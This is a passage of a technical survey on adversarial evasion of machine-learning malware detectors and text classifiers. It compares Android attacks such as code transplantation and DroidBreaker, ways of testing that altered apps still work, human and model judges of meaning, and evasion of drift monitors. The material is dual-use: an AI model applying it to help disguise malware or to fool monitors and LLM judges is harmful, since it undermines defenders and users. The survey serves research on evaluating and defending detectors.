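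They then placed each slice in a minimal app written for this purpose and extracted the app's features. After subtracting the three features that the minimal app already had, they were left with the desired feature and an estimate of the side effects. They discarded every slice whose total contribution pointed towards malware, which could happen even when the desired feature was benign, because the surrounding code could contain suspicious features.

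In the attack phase, Pierazzi and colleagues compared the stored slices with the malicious app. If r is the binary feature vector of a slice and x is that of the app, the slice adds only the features that are 1 in r and 0 in x, written r ∧ ¬x. They ranked the slices by the effect of these new features on the score and added the slices to the plan one by one.

The attack excluded any slice that required more than one new permission or a permission that Android classifies as dangerous, because early tests produced apps with too many permissions. Once the estimated score was low enough, the attack inserted all the chosen slices at once and checked the classification of the finished app. The new code sat behind conditions that were always false, so it would not run. These conditions were chosen so that a program that removes unused code would not recognise them.

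The experiment had two settings. In the low-confidence setting, the attack stopped as soon as the estimated score fell below zero. In the high-confidence setting, it continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps. The table gives the results for both classifiers.

| Classifier | Setting | Apps edited without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
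| DREBIN | High confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% evasion rate excludes apps for which FlowDroid, the program analysis tool used for transplantation, produced an error. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these errors to bugs in the tool, not to the attack. Excluding these apps is reasonable for testing whether an evading version can exist. For measuring how often the attack works in practice, failed edits count as failed attacks, and the third column gives the success rates.

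Evading Sec-SVM required more features, more than 50 on average. Pierazzi and colleagues had selected the 10,000 most useful features for the classifiers. They plotted the total number of features added but did not report η separately, so the experiment does not show how many of the changes were side effects. The estimates from the minimal app were still good enough to guide the search, since every app that the tool successfully edited evaded the classifier.

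The attack on Sec-SVM had to change more features, but this did not make it much harder. A single slice can add several features, so changing 50 features does not take 50 separate edits. Pierazzi and colleagues compared several statistics of the altered apps with those of benign apps and found little difference between the attacks on the two classifiers. In both attacks, the vast majority of altered apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. They conclude that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

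Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). Choosing the slices took almost no time in comparison, because the attacker only had to combine stored vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that criminals could therefore offer such alterations as an automated service.

The experiment dates from 2020, and researchers have since disputed whether the attack is practical. Scano and colleagues argue that transplantation adds too many uncontrolled features and becomes unreliable when an attacker has to insert many components. In their assessment, only a small share of altered apps keep their intended behaviour. They also criticise the original smoke test as too weak because it showed only that the apps installed and started.

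The error rates from the original experiment fit part of this criticism. They rise from 10.5% in the easiest setting to 26.7% in the hardest, which required the most added code. A better transplantation tool might avoid many of these errors, but it would not remove the side effects of copying whole slices.

Scano and colleagues report that their own fine-grained attack evaded four Android detectors at high rates with few queries, and roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners on VirusTotal. They disagree with Pierazzi and colleagues about how reliably transplantation produces working malware, but both groups found that an attacker can evade learned detectors by altering real apps.

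## Preserved semantics and how it is tested

Disputes about whether altered malware still works are hard to settle, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

### Why no general check exists

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, gives a strict definition of equivalence. Two programs are equivalent only if, for every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both stop or neither does.

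In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. Suppose program Q runs a program P on a fixed input, discards its output and then prints "done", while program R only prints "done". Q and R behave the same exactly when P stops, so a procedure that could always compare them would reveal whether P stops.

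It is still possible to prove that two particular programs behave the same. For example, renaming foo to fact throughout the factorial program clearly leaves its results unchanged. But an attacker who produces thousands of altered files needs a method that doesn't require a separate proof for each one, so researchers rely on edits that preserve behaviour by construction and on tests.

### Preserved by construction

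An attacker can limit the attack to edits, such as adding code that never runs, for which there is a general argument that they don't change the program's behavior. If the argument is correct, it covers every input, which no set of tests can do. But a tool may implement the edit incorrectly or apply it where the argument does not hold.

In C, the condition `b != 0 && a / b > 2` checks that b is not zero before dividing by it. If a tool swaps the two halves, treating "and" as giving the same result in either order, the new program divides by zero whenever b is 0.

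Published tools contain many errors of this kind. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), a study of defect detection in source code, took 39 C and C++ transformations, all described as preserving behaviour, from four earlier publications. A manual check found that 23 of them changed the program's behaviour. The sample is small and does not come from malware research, but it shows that labelling a transformation "semantics-preserving" is not enough to establish that it preserves behaviour.

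*PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack on Windows malware detectors in which the added code does run. The attack inserts small functions that leave the processor's registers and memory unchanged, and calls them right after one of the program's own function calls. The paper says the attack preserves the original semantics "unconditionally", but when its researchers ran evading variants in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing malware, 86% to 97% kept their malicious behaviour, depending on the configuration. Programs can depend on more than registers and memory. Some, for instance, read data from a fixed position in their own file and can fail if an edit moves that data.

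### Agreement on a finite test suite

Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence through a test suite Υ, an idea they took from the original research on software transplantation. *Programmable Distributions* defines equivalence over all inputs but also uses tests to check it, accepting a transformation if every test in a project's existing suite has the same outcome as before.

The choice of tests also determines what "the same" means. One test may compare a program's outputs, while another compares the instructions it executes. A *PhantomCall* variant can pass the first but will always fail the second, because its added functions run. Pierazzi and colleagues mention both tests, since an attacker may also want to keep the execution trace unchanged to avoid suspicion when an analyst runs the program. An evaluator who reports preserved semantics therefore has to say which tests the files passed.

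A test suite can pass a broken program if no test runs the broken part. For example, a program might send a report on the first day of each month. An attacker's tool might rename the function that sends it but miss one reference to that function, which the program stores as text and looks up only when it needs the function.

| Test date | Original program | Altered program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
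| 12th of the month | Starts, reads the date, exits | Starts, reads the date, exits | Same |
| 1st of the month | Starts, reads the date, sends the report, exits | Starts, reads the date, crashes | Different |

If a program is written to act on only one day of the month, tests on other days cannot show whether an alteration has broken that action. When the program's day is not the 12th, a suite that runs only on the 12th passes the broken program, however often it is repeated. Even 50 tests on random days of a 30-day month have a (29/30)^50, or about 18%, chance of all missing the fault.

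Malware makes this problem worse because it often waits for a trigger, such as a command from its operator. The attacker's search can also make it worse if it keeps any variant that passes the tests and evades the detector. Variants that have lost their malicious code evade the detector more easily, so the search may favour broken files that the tests miss.

### From a valid file to matching traces

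The checks used for software form a ladder, on which each step tells the evaluator more than the one below it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File format | The headers, sections and tables follow the rules of the format. | The program may not start. |
| Build | Tools can reassemble the edited parts into a package. | The device may reject the package. |
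| Installation | The device accepts the package. | The program may crash at startup. |
| Launch | The program starts and runs without crashing. | Its malicious part may no longer work. |
| Logs | The system log contains no fatal errors, or contains messages that the tester planted. | A change in behaviour may leave no log entry. |
| Call traces | The altered program makes the same monitored system calls as the original. | Other behaviour may differ, or the test may not trigger it. |

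Some studies use only the weakest kind of test. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) evaluates a defence against attacks that it describes as preserving malware functionality. It checks the Windows file's structure, sections, import table and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. It reports that 92.4% of files passed and 29.3% evaded the detector. Its figure for preserved functionality, 27.0%, is the product of these two numbers. None of the checks involves running the program, so the figure can show only that the files are well formed.

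Scano and colleagues surveyed how ten earlier Android attacks were tested. All ten teams checked that the altered app could be built. This was the only check for GenDroid and EAGLE. Yang and colleagues, testing their 2017 transplantation attack, also installed the app but did not launch it. Three more teams, including Pierazzi and colleagues in 2020, installed and launched it. The other four also examined log messages, but none compared call traces. Many of the checks were manual and covered only a few apps, and none of the ten teams released the code for them.

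Scano and colleagues use the term "smoke tests" for the checks up to installation and "runtime tests" for the later ones. They argue that even launching an app and clicking through it is a weak test of malware, because malicious code often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen or writing to the log.

The survey also rates how many altered apps stay functional. It gives a high rating to five attacks that edit only a few kinds of component, including the two that had only been built. These five ratings are expectations, since Scano and colleagues retested only three of the ten attacks.

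### How the trace comparison works

Their own test runs each app twice on a real phone, once in its original form and once altered. They chose a phone over an emulator because some malware detects emulators and hides its behaviour there. The test has five steps:

1. Extract from the original app the system functions that matter for security, such as those for storage, networking and communication between parts of an app.
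2. Run the original app and record which of these functions it calls. A program called DroidBot operates the app by working through its buttons and menus in a fixed order, so that both runs receive the same treatment.
3. Reset the phone.
4. Run the altered app in the same way and monitor the same functions.
5. Compare the two runs.

The altered app fails if it causes a fatal error or if the log shows that injected code ran, since that code is supposed to stay inactive. It also fails if a monitored function that appeared in the original app's run is missing from the altered app's run.

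Scano and colleagues ran smoke tests on up to 100 altered apps per attack. Runtime tests take longer, so they ran those on a random sample of 50 apps, for four minutes each. The test phone used Android 11.

### Apps that install but do not work

The original transplantation code produced only four apps that evaded DREBIN and none that evaded Sec-SVM, because the always-false conditions around the added code no longer worked with the editing tool. After Scano and colleagues fixed this, every app could be built and installed, but none of the 50 tested ran. FlowDroid had added classes with an invalid setting, which Android rejects at startup. After a second fix removed these classes, all 50 ran.

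Scano and colleagues could not get ADE, the older fine-grained tool, to produce a single working package from their data, so they tested altered apps that ADE's developers had published. The fourth attack, AdvDroidZero, transplants benign components and requires no knowledge of the detector. For Scano and colleagues' own tool, DroidBreaker, the table combines two experiments, one with full knowledge of the detector and one without, because both gave the same result.

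| Attack | Passed smoke test | Passed log check | Passed trace comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, both fixes | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, published apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

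These results support the claim that smoke tests overstate success. All of ADE's published apps installed, but 30 of the 50 tested crashed and only 8 passed the full comparison. For example, ADE renamed a class in some places but not in its definition, which an installation test cannot detect, and the app crashed as soon as it needed that class.

The figure for repaired transplantation is less certain, because Scano and colleagues list 32 passing apps in their results table but give 38 in the text. With only 50 apps per attack, the difference matters. DroidBreaker's 46 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of 81% to 97%. If 32 apps passed after repaired transplantation, its interval is 50% to 76%, entirely below DroidBreaker's. If 38 passed, the interval is 63% to 86%, which overlaps with DroidBreaker's.

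All four of DroidBreaker's failures are attributed to causes other than the attack itself. Two apps were protected against repackaging and broke even when taken apart and reassembled unchanged. For the other two, the monitoring software could not record a complete trace. These explanations are reasonable, but in the first two cases the attacker still has no working file. Faults in the monitoring software could also have caused some of the rival attacks' failures.

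### Evasion rates after counting broken apps

If the attacker knows the model, DroidBreaker and repaired transplantation both evade DREBIN and Sec-SVM every time, so their success depends on how many of the altered apps still work. DroidBreaker changes an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, compared with 20.7 and 26.6 for transplantation.

In the other setting, the attacker can only submit apps and read the scores. Scano and colleagues allowed 40 queries per app and up to 300 changes. Their tool uses up to six of the queries to find which kinds of component affect the score most. They randomly selected 100 detected malicious apps from each of two sets, one from the original transplantation study and a newer one called ELSA. Besides DREBIN and Sec-SVM, they attacked APIGraph, which accounts for the meaning of system calls, and MaMaDroid, which models the order of calls.

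The table gives the share of apps that evaded each detector. The numbers in brackets are estimates of the share that evaded it and still worked.

| Data and detector | DroidBreaker, 10 queries | DroidBreaker, 40 queries | AdvDroidZero, 10 queries | AdvDroidZero, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older data, DREBIN | 94% (86%) | 94% (86%) | 65% (37%) | 84% (48%) |
| Older data, Sec-SVM | 96% (88%) | 96% (88%) | 76% (43%) | 89% (51%) |
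| Older data, APIGraph | 94% (86%) | 95% (87%) | 45% (26%) | 70% (40%) |
| Older data, MaMaDroid | 100% (92%) | 100% (92%) | 88% (50%) | 93% (53%) |
| ELSA, DREBIN | 95% (87%) | 96% (88%) | 10% (6%) | 31% (18%) |
| ELSA, Sec-SVM | 95% (87%) | 95% (87%) | 15% (8%) | 33% (19%) |
| ELSA, APIGraph | 66% (61%) | 85% (78%) | 9% (5%) | 30% (17%) |

Scano and colleagues obtained the estimates by multiplying each evasion rate by the attack's average share of functional apps. This assumes that the share is the same for every detector and every number of queries, which they did not test. With 40 queries, AdvDroidZero appears to defeat DREBIN on the older data in 84% of cases, but by this estimate fewer than half of the attempts yield a working app that evades the detector.

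DroidBreaker's apps were also submitted to about 70 commercial scanners on VirusTotal, with ten queries per app. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged an original app and 13% flagged the altered version. Signing the original app with a new certificate, which changes the file's fingerprint but not its code, lowered the rate to 22%, so part of the drop was not due to the edits.

### What the trace comparison can still miss

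The trace comparison requires the altered app to call the monitored functions that the original called, but it allows additional calls. As described, it checks which functions the app calls, not what information the app passes to them. DroidBreaker encrypts web addresses and decrypts them while the app runs. If the decryption produced a wrong address, the app would still call the networking function and could pass the test without reaching its server.

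Four minutes of clicking may also fail to trigger the malicious part, as in the monthly report example. If the malware needs a server that no longer exists, neither version will show the malicious behaviour, and their traces will match. Testing fifty apps on one phone model with one version of Android also leaves many conditions untested. Before the experiment, Scano and colleagues excluded apps protected by packers, which compress or encrypt a program's code and make it harder to edit.

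A trace comparison can also reject an app that works. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked Windows malware detectors that examine a program's sequence of system calls. They found that the same malware can behave very differently each time it runs. Suppose a program contacts one of two servers at random, using a different function for each. If an evaluator runs the unaltered program twice and requires the first run's calls to reappear in the second, the program fails the test half the time.

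Repeated runs reduce this error. After five runs, the chance that a given server has not appeared is 1 in 32. Digregorio and colleagues ran each sample several times before and after editing it, and report that 89% of the altered malware kept its original behaviour. Scano and colleagues instead operate the app the same way in both runs. They do not report how often an original app fails when compared with itself, so some failures in their table may come from variation between runs.

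This could matter for the repaired transplantation attack, which leaves the original code in place. Scano and colleagues attribute its failures to the always-false conditions, which they think stop some calls from happening. Comparing each original app with itself across runs would show how many failures remain to be explained.

Scano and colleagues also designed the test, repaired one competing attack, tested another on different apps and compared all of them with their own tool, DroidBreaker. This does not invalidate the results, and crashes at startup leave little room for interpretation. The results for DroidBreaker and repaired transplantation are closer, so that comparison needs confirmation from a team with no attack of its own.

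### Judging the meaning of a text

An evaluator can at least run a program. A film review or an email does nothing when executed, so someone has to judge whether an altered text still means the same. Attacks on text classifiers usually leave this to another model, which turns each text into a vector and measures how closely the two vectors u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

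The result is 1 if the directions are identical. The attack accepts an altered text if this cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people agreed with such automatic checks. It examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

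Earlier studies had often asked people how similar two texts were, but sentences that differ in only one word can look similar even when their meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

They then used human judgments to find stricter similarity thresholds. TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5. The new version required 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and a grammar checker rejected any text with new errors. The table compares the original attack with the stricter version. All five classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The first three datasets contain reviews, and the other two contain pairs of sentences, where the model classifies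 whether one follows from the other.

| Dataset | Human rating, original | Human rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

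The attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, although the Yelp texts were still slightly below the required standard. Removing the threshold for single words had the largest effect, raising the success rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker changed it by less than two points.

TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same stricter constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search was slightly better. TextFooler's advantage had come from weaker checks. The models tested are now outdated, and a better paraphrasing method might find valid examples that synonym replacement misses. Still, the 2020 results show how much a success rate can depend on the test for preserved meaning.

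Even a perfect test of meaning would not suit every task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

### Second-order adversarial examples

A model that checks whether an altered text keeps its meaning can make mistakes, and an attack may exploit them. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls an altered text a second-order adversarial example if it fools the checking model. A first-order example passes the check correctly and fools the classifier under attack.

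Morris illustrates this with a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given that two bearded men sit side by side, it correctly accepts the statement that two men are sitting down. When the statement is changed to say that two women are standing down, the classifier correctly reports a contradiction. But the similarity model gives the two statements a score of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would count this as a successful adversarial example, even though the error is in the similarity model rather than the classifier.

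To measure how easily a check can be fooled, Morris attacked the similarity models themselves. The attack replaced at least three words with their opposites and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. Morris compared its success rate at every threshold with that of a synonym attack on a classifier. The check's overall score is the area under the curve of one rate plotted against the other, divided by the product of the two attacks' highest rates, and it lies between 0 and 1. A good check scores close to 1 because it accepts many examples from the synonym attack (first-order examples) before it accepts those from the attack on the similarity model (second-order examples).

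The experiment covered three datasets with three classifiers each. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares whole sentences, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and did worse in all nine cases. At any threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones, so most successful attacks may have been genuine. But the attacks used simple word lists and only 100 texts per test, and a stronger search might fool the checks more often.

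BERTScore did better than the Universal Sentence Encoder on two of three paraphrase-recognition datasets, the two that most resembled adversarial changes. The ranking was reversed under attack, so a check that does better on a fixed set of examples can still be weaker when an attacker searches for its mistakes.

### Language models as judges

More recent studies often ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two human annotators on 150 random examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

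κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The language model's agreement with the two people was 0.680 and 0.639, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.634. The model did well as a judge, since it agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other. But the score of 0.634 also means that people often disagree about whether a text has kept its meaning.

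*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to check edits of restaurant reviews. Each edit was supposed to change the opinion about one aspect, such as the food, and leave the rest alone. Most human readers judged that 89 of the 529 edits failed to change the intended aspect. The two models together rejected 84% of these, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. But they also rejected half of the edits that people considered correct, partly because of awkward wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover.

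A judge this strict would make an attack's success rate look lower than it is. The judges were also not fully consistent. Only 86% to 94% of accepted edits passed again when the researchers presented them in a different order.

A judge that approves most rewrites can also look reliable simply because the texts barely change. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites text, therefore reports the judge's verdicts on 313 pairs together with the edit distance, which measures how much the text has changed. On structured data, the judge treated a change in the layout of a JSON file as a change in the message. The tool's developers attribute this to the judge and the very small number of JSON files, not to errors in the rewriting.

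These figures measure how judges perform on collections of edits. An attacker who can query the judge will look for texts it gets wrong, as Morris did with the older similarity models, and a random sample of 150 examples may contain none of those texts.

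## Plausibility and who has to be convinced

A phishing email can keep its meaning after an adversarial change and still fail because its strange wording makes the reader suspect that a machine wrote it. The plausibility constraint excludes such an email, even though its semantics are preserved. Pierazzi and colleagues consider an object plausible if it passes every test in the set Π and so looks to a human like a valid member of the data distribution, meaning the objects the system ordinarily receives.

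This definition combines a human impression with a statistical property. Researchers also criticise attacks for traces that the editing tool leaves in a file, whether or not a person would notice them. "Plausible" can therefore mean three things, and each needs its own test.

### Three properties under one name

An object is inconspicuous if a person who inspects it notices nothing odd. It is typical if its measurable properties, such as its size or number of permissions, are in the usual range for its class. It is free of tool traces if nothing in it reveals the program that edited it.

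An app with transplanted code can look normal to its user and be typical in size, yet still contain a trace of the tool that transplanted it. Scano and colleagues describe a placeholder telephony class whose method for reading the phone's identification number only raises an error with the message "Stub!". The user never sees this, and one short class hardly changes the app's size, but a defender who knows the tool can search for the class.

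DroidBreaker barely changes an app's size, but it can give the app's components meaningless names, which analysts will see when they open the code. Whether these names count as a tool trace depends on how many ordinary apps have similar ones.

Glasses are common, but a particular pair can still attract attention. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes how Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern designed to mislead face recognition, cut it into the shape of an eyeglass frame and attached it to ordinary glasses. The glasses fooled the system, but Sharif and colleagues later called the frames conspicuous and used a generative model to give them a more natural pattern.

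Even an unaltered object can look suspicious. In the largest study of altered texts described below, readers mistook 21% of the original reviews for computer-altered ones.

### What chance performance means

Some people are suspicious of everything, so a user study should mix altered and unaltered objects and compare how often participants flag each. Let h be the share of altered objects they flag and f the share of unaltered ones. If both kinds are equally common, the share of correct answers is:

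accuracy = ½h + ½(1 − f)

A participant who guesses flags adversarial and genuine objects equally often, so h equals f and accuracy is 50%, which is chance performance. An attack reduces participants to chance when its objects arouse as much suspicion as genuine ones, even if both arouse a lot.

A small study cannot establish this. If ten people judge ten objects each and get 50 of the 100 answers right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so their true accuracy could still be clearly above chance.

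The baseline matters too. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) had crowdworkers judge whether altered pictures from an image generator were real, with three workers per picture and a majority vote. The workers accepted 74.3% as real for one type of alteration and 70.8% for another, less than four percentage points below the rate for unaltered pictures from the same generator. This comparison isolates the effect of the attack, but testing whether the pictures could pass as photographs would have required real photographs as the baseline.

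### A study with 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found only six earlier papers on text attacks that had asked people about both meaning and naturalness. Five of them had fewer than ten participants.

For their own study, they recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through a crowdsourcing platform. The texts were English film and service reviews of at most 50 words. Nine attacks had replaced words in some of the reviews to mislead sentiment classifiers.

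Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and in mixed order. The originals were not the source texts of the altered reviews, so participants could not find an alteration by comparing two versions. They labelled each review as positive or negative, rated its clarity and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Measure | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
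|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the correct sentiment | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Readers judged the text computer-altered | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

These rates correspond to an accuracy of about 69%, well above chance. Even for the least suspicious attack, FGA, readers flagged 46.5% of the texts, more than twice the rate for originals. When they flagged an altered text, they identified 45% of the altered words.

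Plausibility and preserved meaning did not always go together. Readers flagged 50.6% of the texts from the BAE attack, one of the lowest rates, but chose the correct sentiment for 55.4% of them, barely better than guessing. They chose the correct sentiment for 86.8% of the texts from the Kuleshov attack but flagged 63.9% of them. An evaluator who runs only one of these tests could therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

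Participants were much more suspicious of altered texts they found unclear. They flagged 87% of the altered texts they gave the lowest clarity rating, but only 26% of those they gave the highest, which was close to the overall rate for original texts. They were also more suspicious of texts with more replaced words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious, but this result is doubtful. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors, but the analysis appears to treat "yes" as meaning that the reader saw errors. If so, the result reverses, and readers flagged 73% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 45% of those they considered correct.

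In a separate comparison of altered texts with their originals, readers reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while an automatic grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. This gap is a problem for studies that use such a checker in place of human readers, and it may help explain why the grammar checker had so little effect in the stricter version of TextFooler.

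The study covers only short, informal reviews, and readers of formal documents might notice different things. Participants were also told that a program might have replaced some words, so they were looking for alterations. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant would probably notice fewer.

### Experts and lay readers

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native English speakers were no better than other readers at detecting altered texts. Their accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 64.6% for participants with professional proficiency and 57.0% for those with limited proficiency. The study did not compare experts with lay people, since anyone can judge a film review.

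Expertise matters more for software, because experts and users see different parts of it. The user of an app sees its icon, its screens and the permissions it requests, while an analyst can also read its manifest and code, including unused code behind an always-false condition. But an analyst who has seen thousands of apps also knows which oddities are common in harmless ones, and may raise fewer false alarms. To evaluate their rewritten source code, Quiring, Maier and Rieck therefore surveyed developers.

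The conditions of the inspection also affect the result. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people's ability to distinguish an altered image from the original depends partly on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. A study that gives analysts an hour per file is therefore weak evidence of what analysts would notice at a company where they have two minutes.

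### Size, counts and distances

Typicality is easier to check automatically. The simplest measures are file size and the number of components. In the experiments where the attacker knew the model, DroidBreaker increased an app's size by an average of 0.17% and changed 8.6 components, while transplantation increased it by 23.87% and changed 913.5.

These figures measure how much each altered app differs from its own original, which an analyst may never have seen. An app that grows from 4 to 5 MB has changed a lot, but 5 MB may be an ordinary size. To test whether an altered app is typical, an evaluator has to compare it with other apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues did when they checked whether altered apps' statistics stayed within the range of benign apps.

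Distribution distances extend this comparison to many features at once. One of them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of ordinary vectors x with a batch of altered vectors y:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

The function k measures how similar two vectors are. The first two terms measure similarity within each batch, and the third measures similarity between the batches. If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the two batch averages. For example, ordinary files of 4 and 6 MB and altered files of 1 and 9 MB both average 5 MB, so this distance is zero even if both altered sizes are unusual. Other choices of k can detect such differences in spread, but the result still describes the batch, not any single file.

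An attacker can also include a distance in the attack's objective. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, did this to find out whether altered malware could avoid both a classifier and a drift monitor, which raises an alarm when the data or the classifier's outputs change over time. They minimised:

L = L_CE + αR

L_CE falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the sample is benign. R penalizes dissimilarity, and α sets its weight. The MMD penalty compares a batch of altered samples with a batch of ordinary malware. The other two penalties compare each sample with its own original, one by Euclidean distance and the other by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

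The experiments used a neural network trained on 2,381 standardised features of Windows programs. Acharya and Zhang measured drift with the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the classifier's scores into bins and adds up:

PSI = Σ (c_b − r_b) ln(c_b / r_b)

Here r_b is the share of unaltered malware in bin b, and c_b is the share of altered malware in that bin. If the shares in two bins change from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the PSI is about 0.04. The table shows the results when the attacker could change each standardised feature by up to 0.1.

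| Penalty | Malware classified as benign | Average PSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| KL divergence | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| MMD | 58.5% | 0.299 |

The Euclidean penalty caused the least drift, but mainly because it prevented the attack from working. Its 3.1% success rate may include malware that the classifier had missed before any change, since the rate counts every malware sample classified as benign after the attack.

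The MMD penalty offered a better trade-off at this budget. With twice the budget, 94.9% of the malware passed as benign at a PSI of 0.333, still below the drift of the unpenalised attack in the table. But with a much smaller budget of 0.0005, the penalty increased drift, and only 3.7% of the malware passed. The KL results are hard to interpret because the method turns each feature vector into a probability distribution, but standardised features can have negative values, which are not valid probabilities.

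Acharya and Zhang altered only vectors and produced no files, so their results do not show whether a working program could have the altered features. Staying close to ordinary malware also does not help the attacker if an analyst inspects the file, because the file then needs to resemble a benign program.

Their drift measure also applies to a batch that consists entirely of altered malware. A monitor in use sees a mixture. Suppose that it compares the old and new distributions of scores by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

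D = max_s |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|

F(s) is the share of files with a score of at most s. If a share w of the new files is altered and the rest are distributed as before, then F_new = (1 − w)F_old + wF_altered. The difference between the new and old distributions is therefore w(F_altered − F_old), which cannot exceed w. If one file in a hundred is altered, D is at most 0.01, however strange that file's score is. A monitor could easily miss a change this small among ordinary fluctuations, so an attacker who sends few files may not need a similarity penalty.

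### The case against requiring plausibility

If an automatic detector alone decides whether to accept a file, an attacker may not care what a person would think of it. Scano and colleagues therefore reject plausibility as a strict requirement and did not enforce it in DroidBreaker. They also object that nobody has tested whether analysts find Android attacks plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues regard transplanted code as plausible by construction and avoid obfuscation because it may look suspicious, but Scano and colleagues note that the attack's always-false conditions are themselves a form of obfuscation.

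In support, they cite Gilmer and colleagues, who in 2018 could not find a compelling real case that "required indistinguishability". But indistinguishability is stricter than plausibility, because it means a person cannot tell the altered object from a particular original, while a plausible object only has to look genuine on its own.

Gilmer and colleagues put the weaker requirement in a separate category, "non-suspicious input", and they do find some of its cases compelling. In one, guards watch an entrance where cameras search for banned people, and the attackers can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. They argue that an attacker would choose a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guards, over glasses that fool only the face recognition system.

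They place malware in a different category, where the attacker can submit any file that delivers its payload and human perception may play no role. Their paper therefore supports Scano and colleagues on malware, but not on adversarial examples in general. It is fair to criticize claims that an attack is plausible when they haven't been tested on analysts, but the lack of tests does not show that plausibility is unnecessary.

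### Audits, reports and retraining

The reply to this objection is that the detector's decision is often not final. Users report suspicious files, analysts examine them, and defenders use them to retrain the detector. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and may be easier to deny. They also describe malware detectors that route files to the right experts. An attack that fools such a detector may delay expert review, but an expert could still examine the file later.

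Who is right therefore depends on who sees the object and how long the attack has to work.

| Deployment | Who else inspects the object | Does it have to look genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner decides alone, and one infection is enough | Nobody before the damage | No |
| A scanner's decisions are audited, and the attacker wants to reuse the method | Malware analysts | Yes, to keep working |
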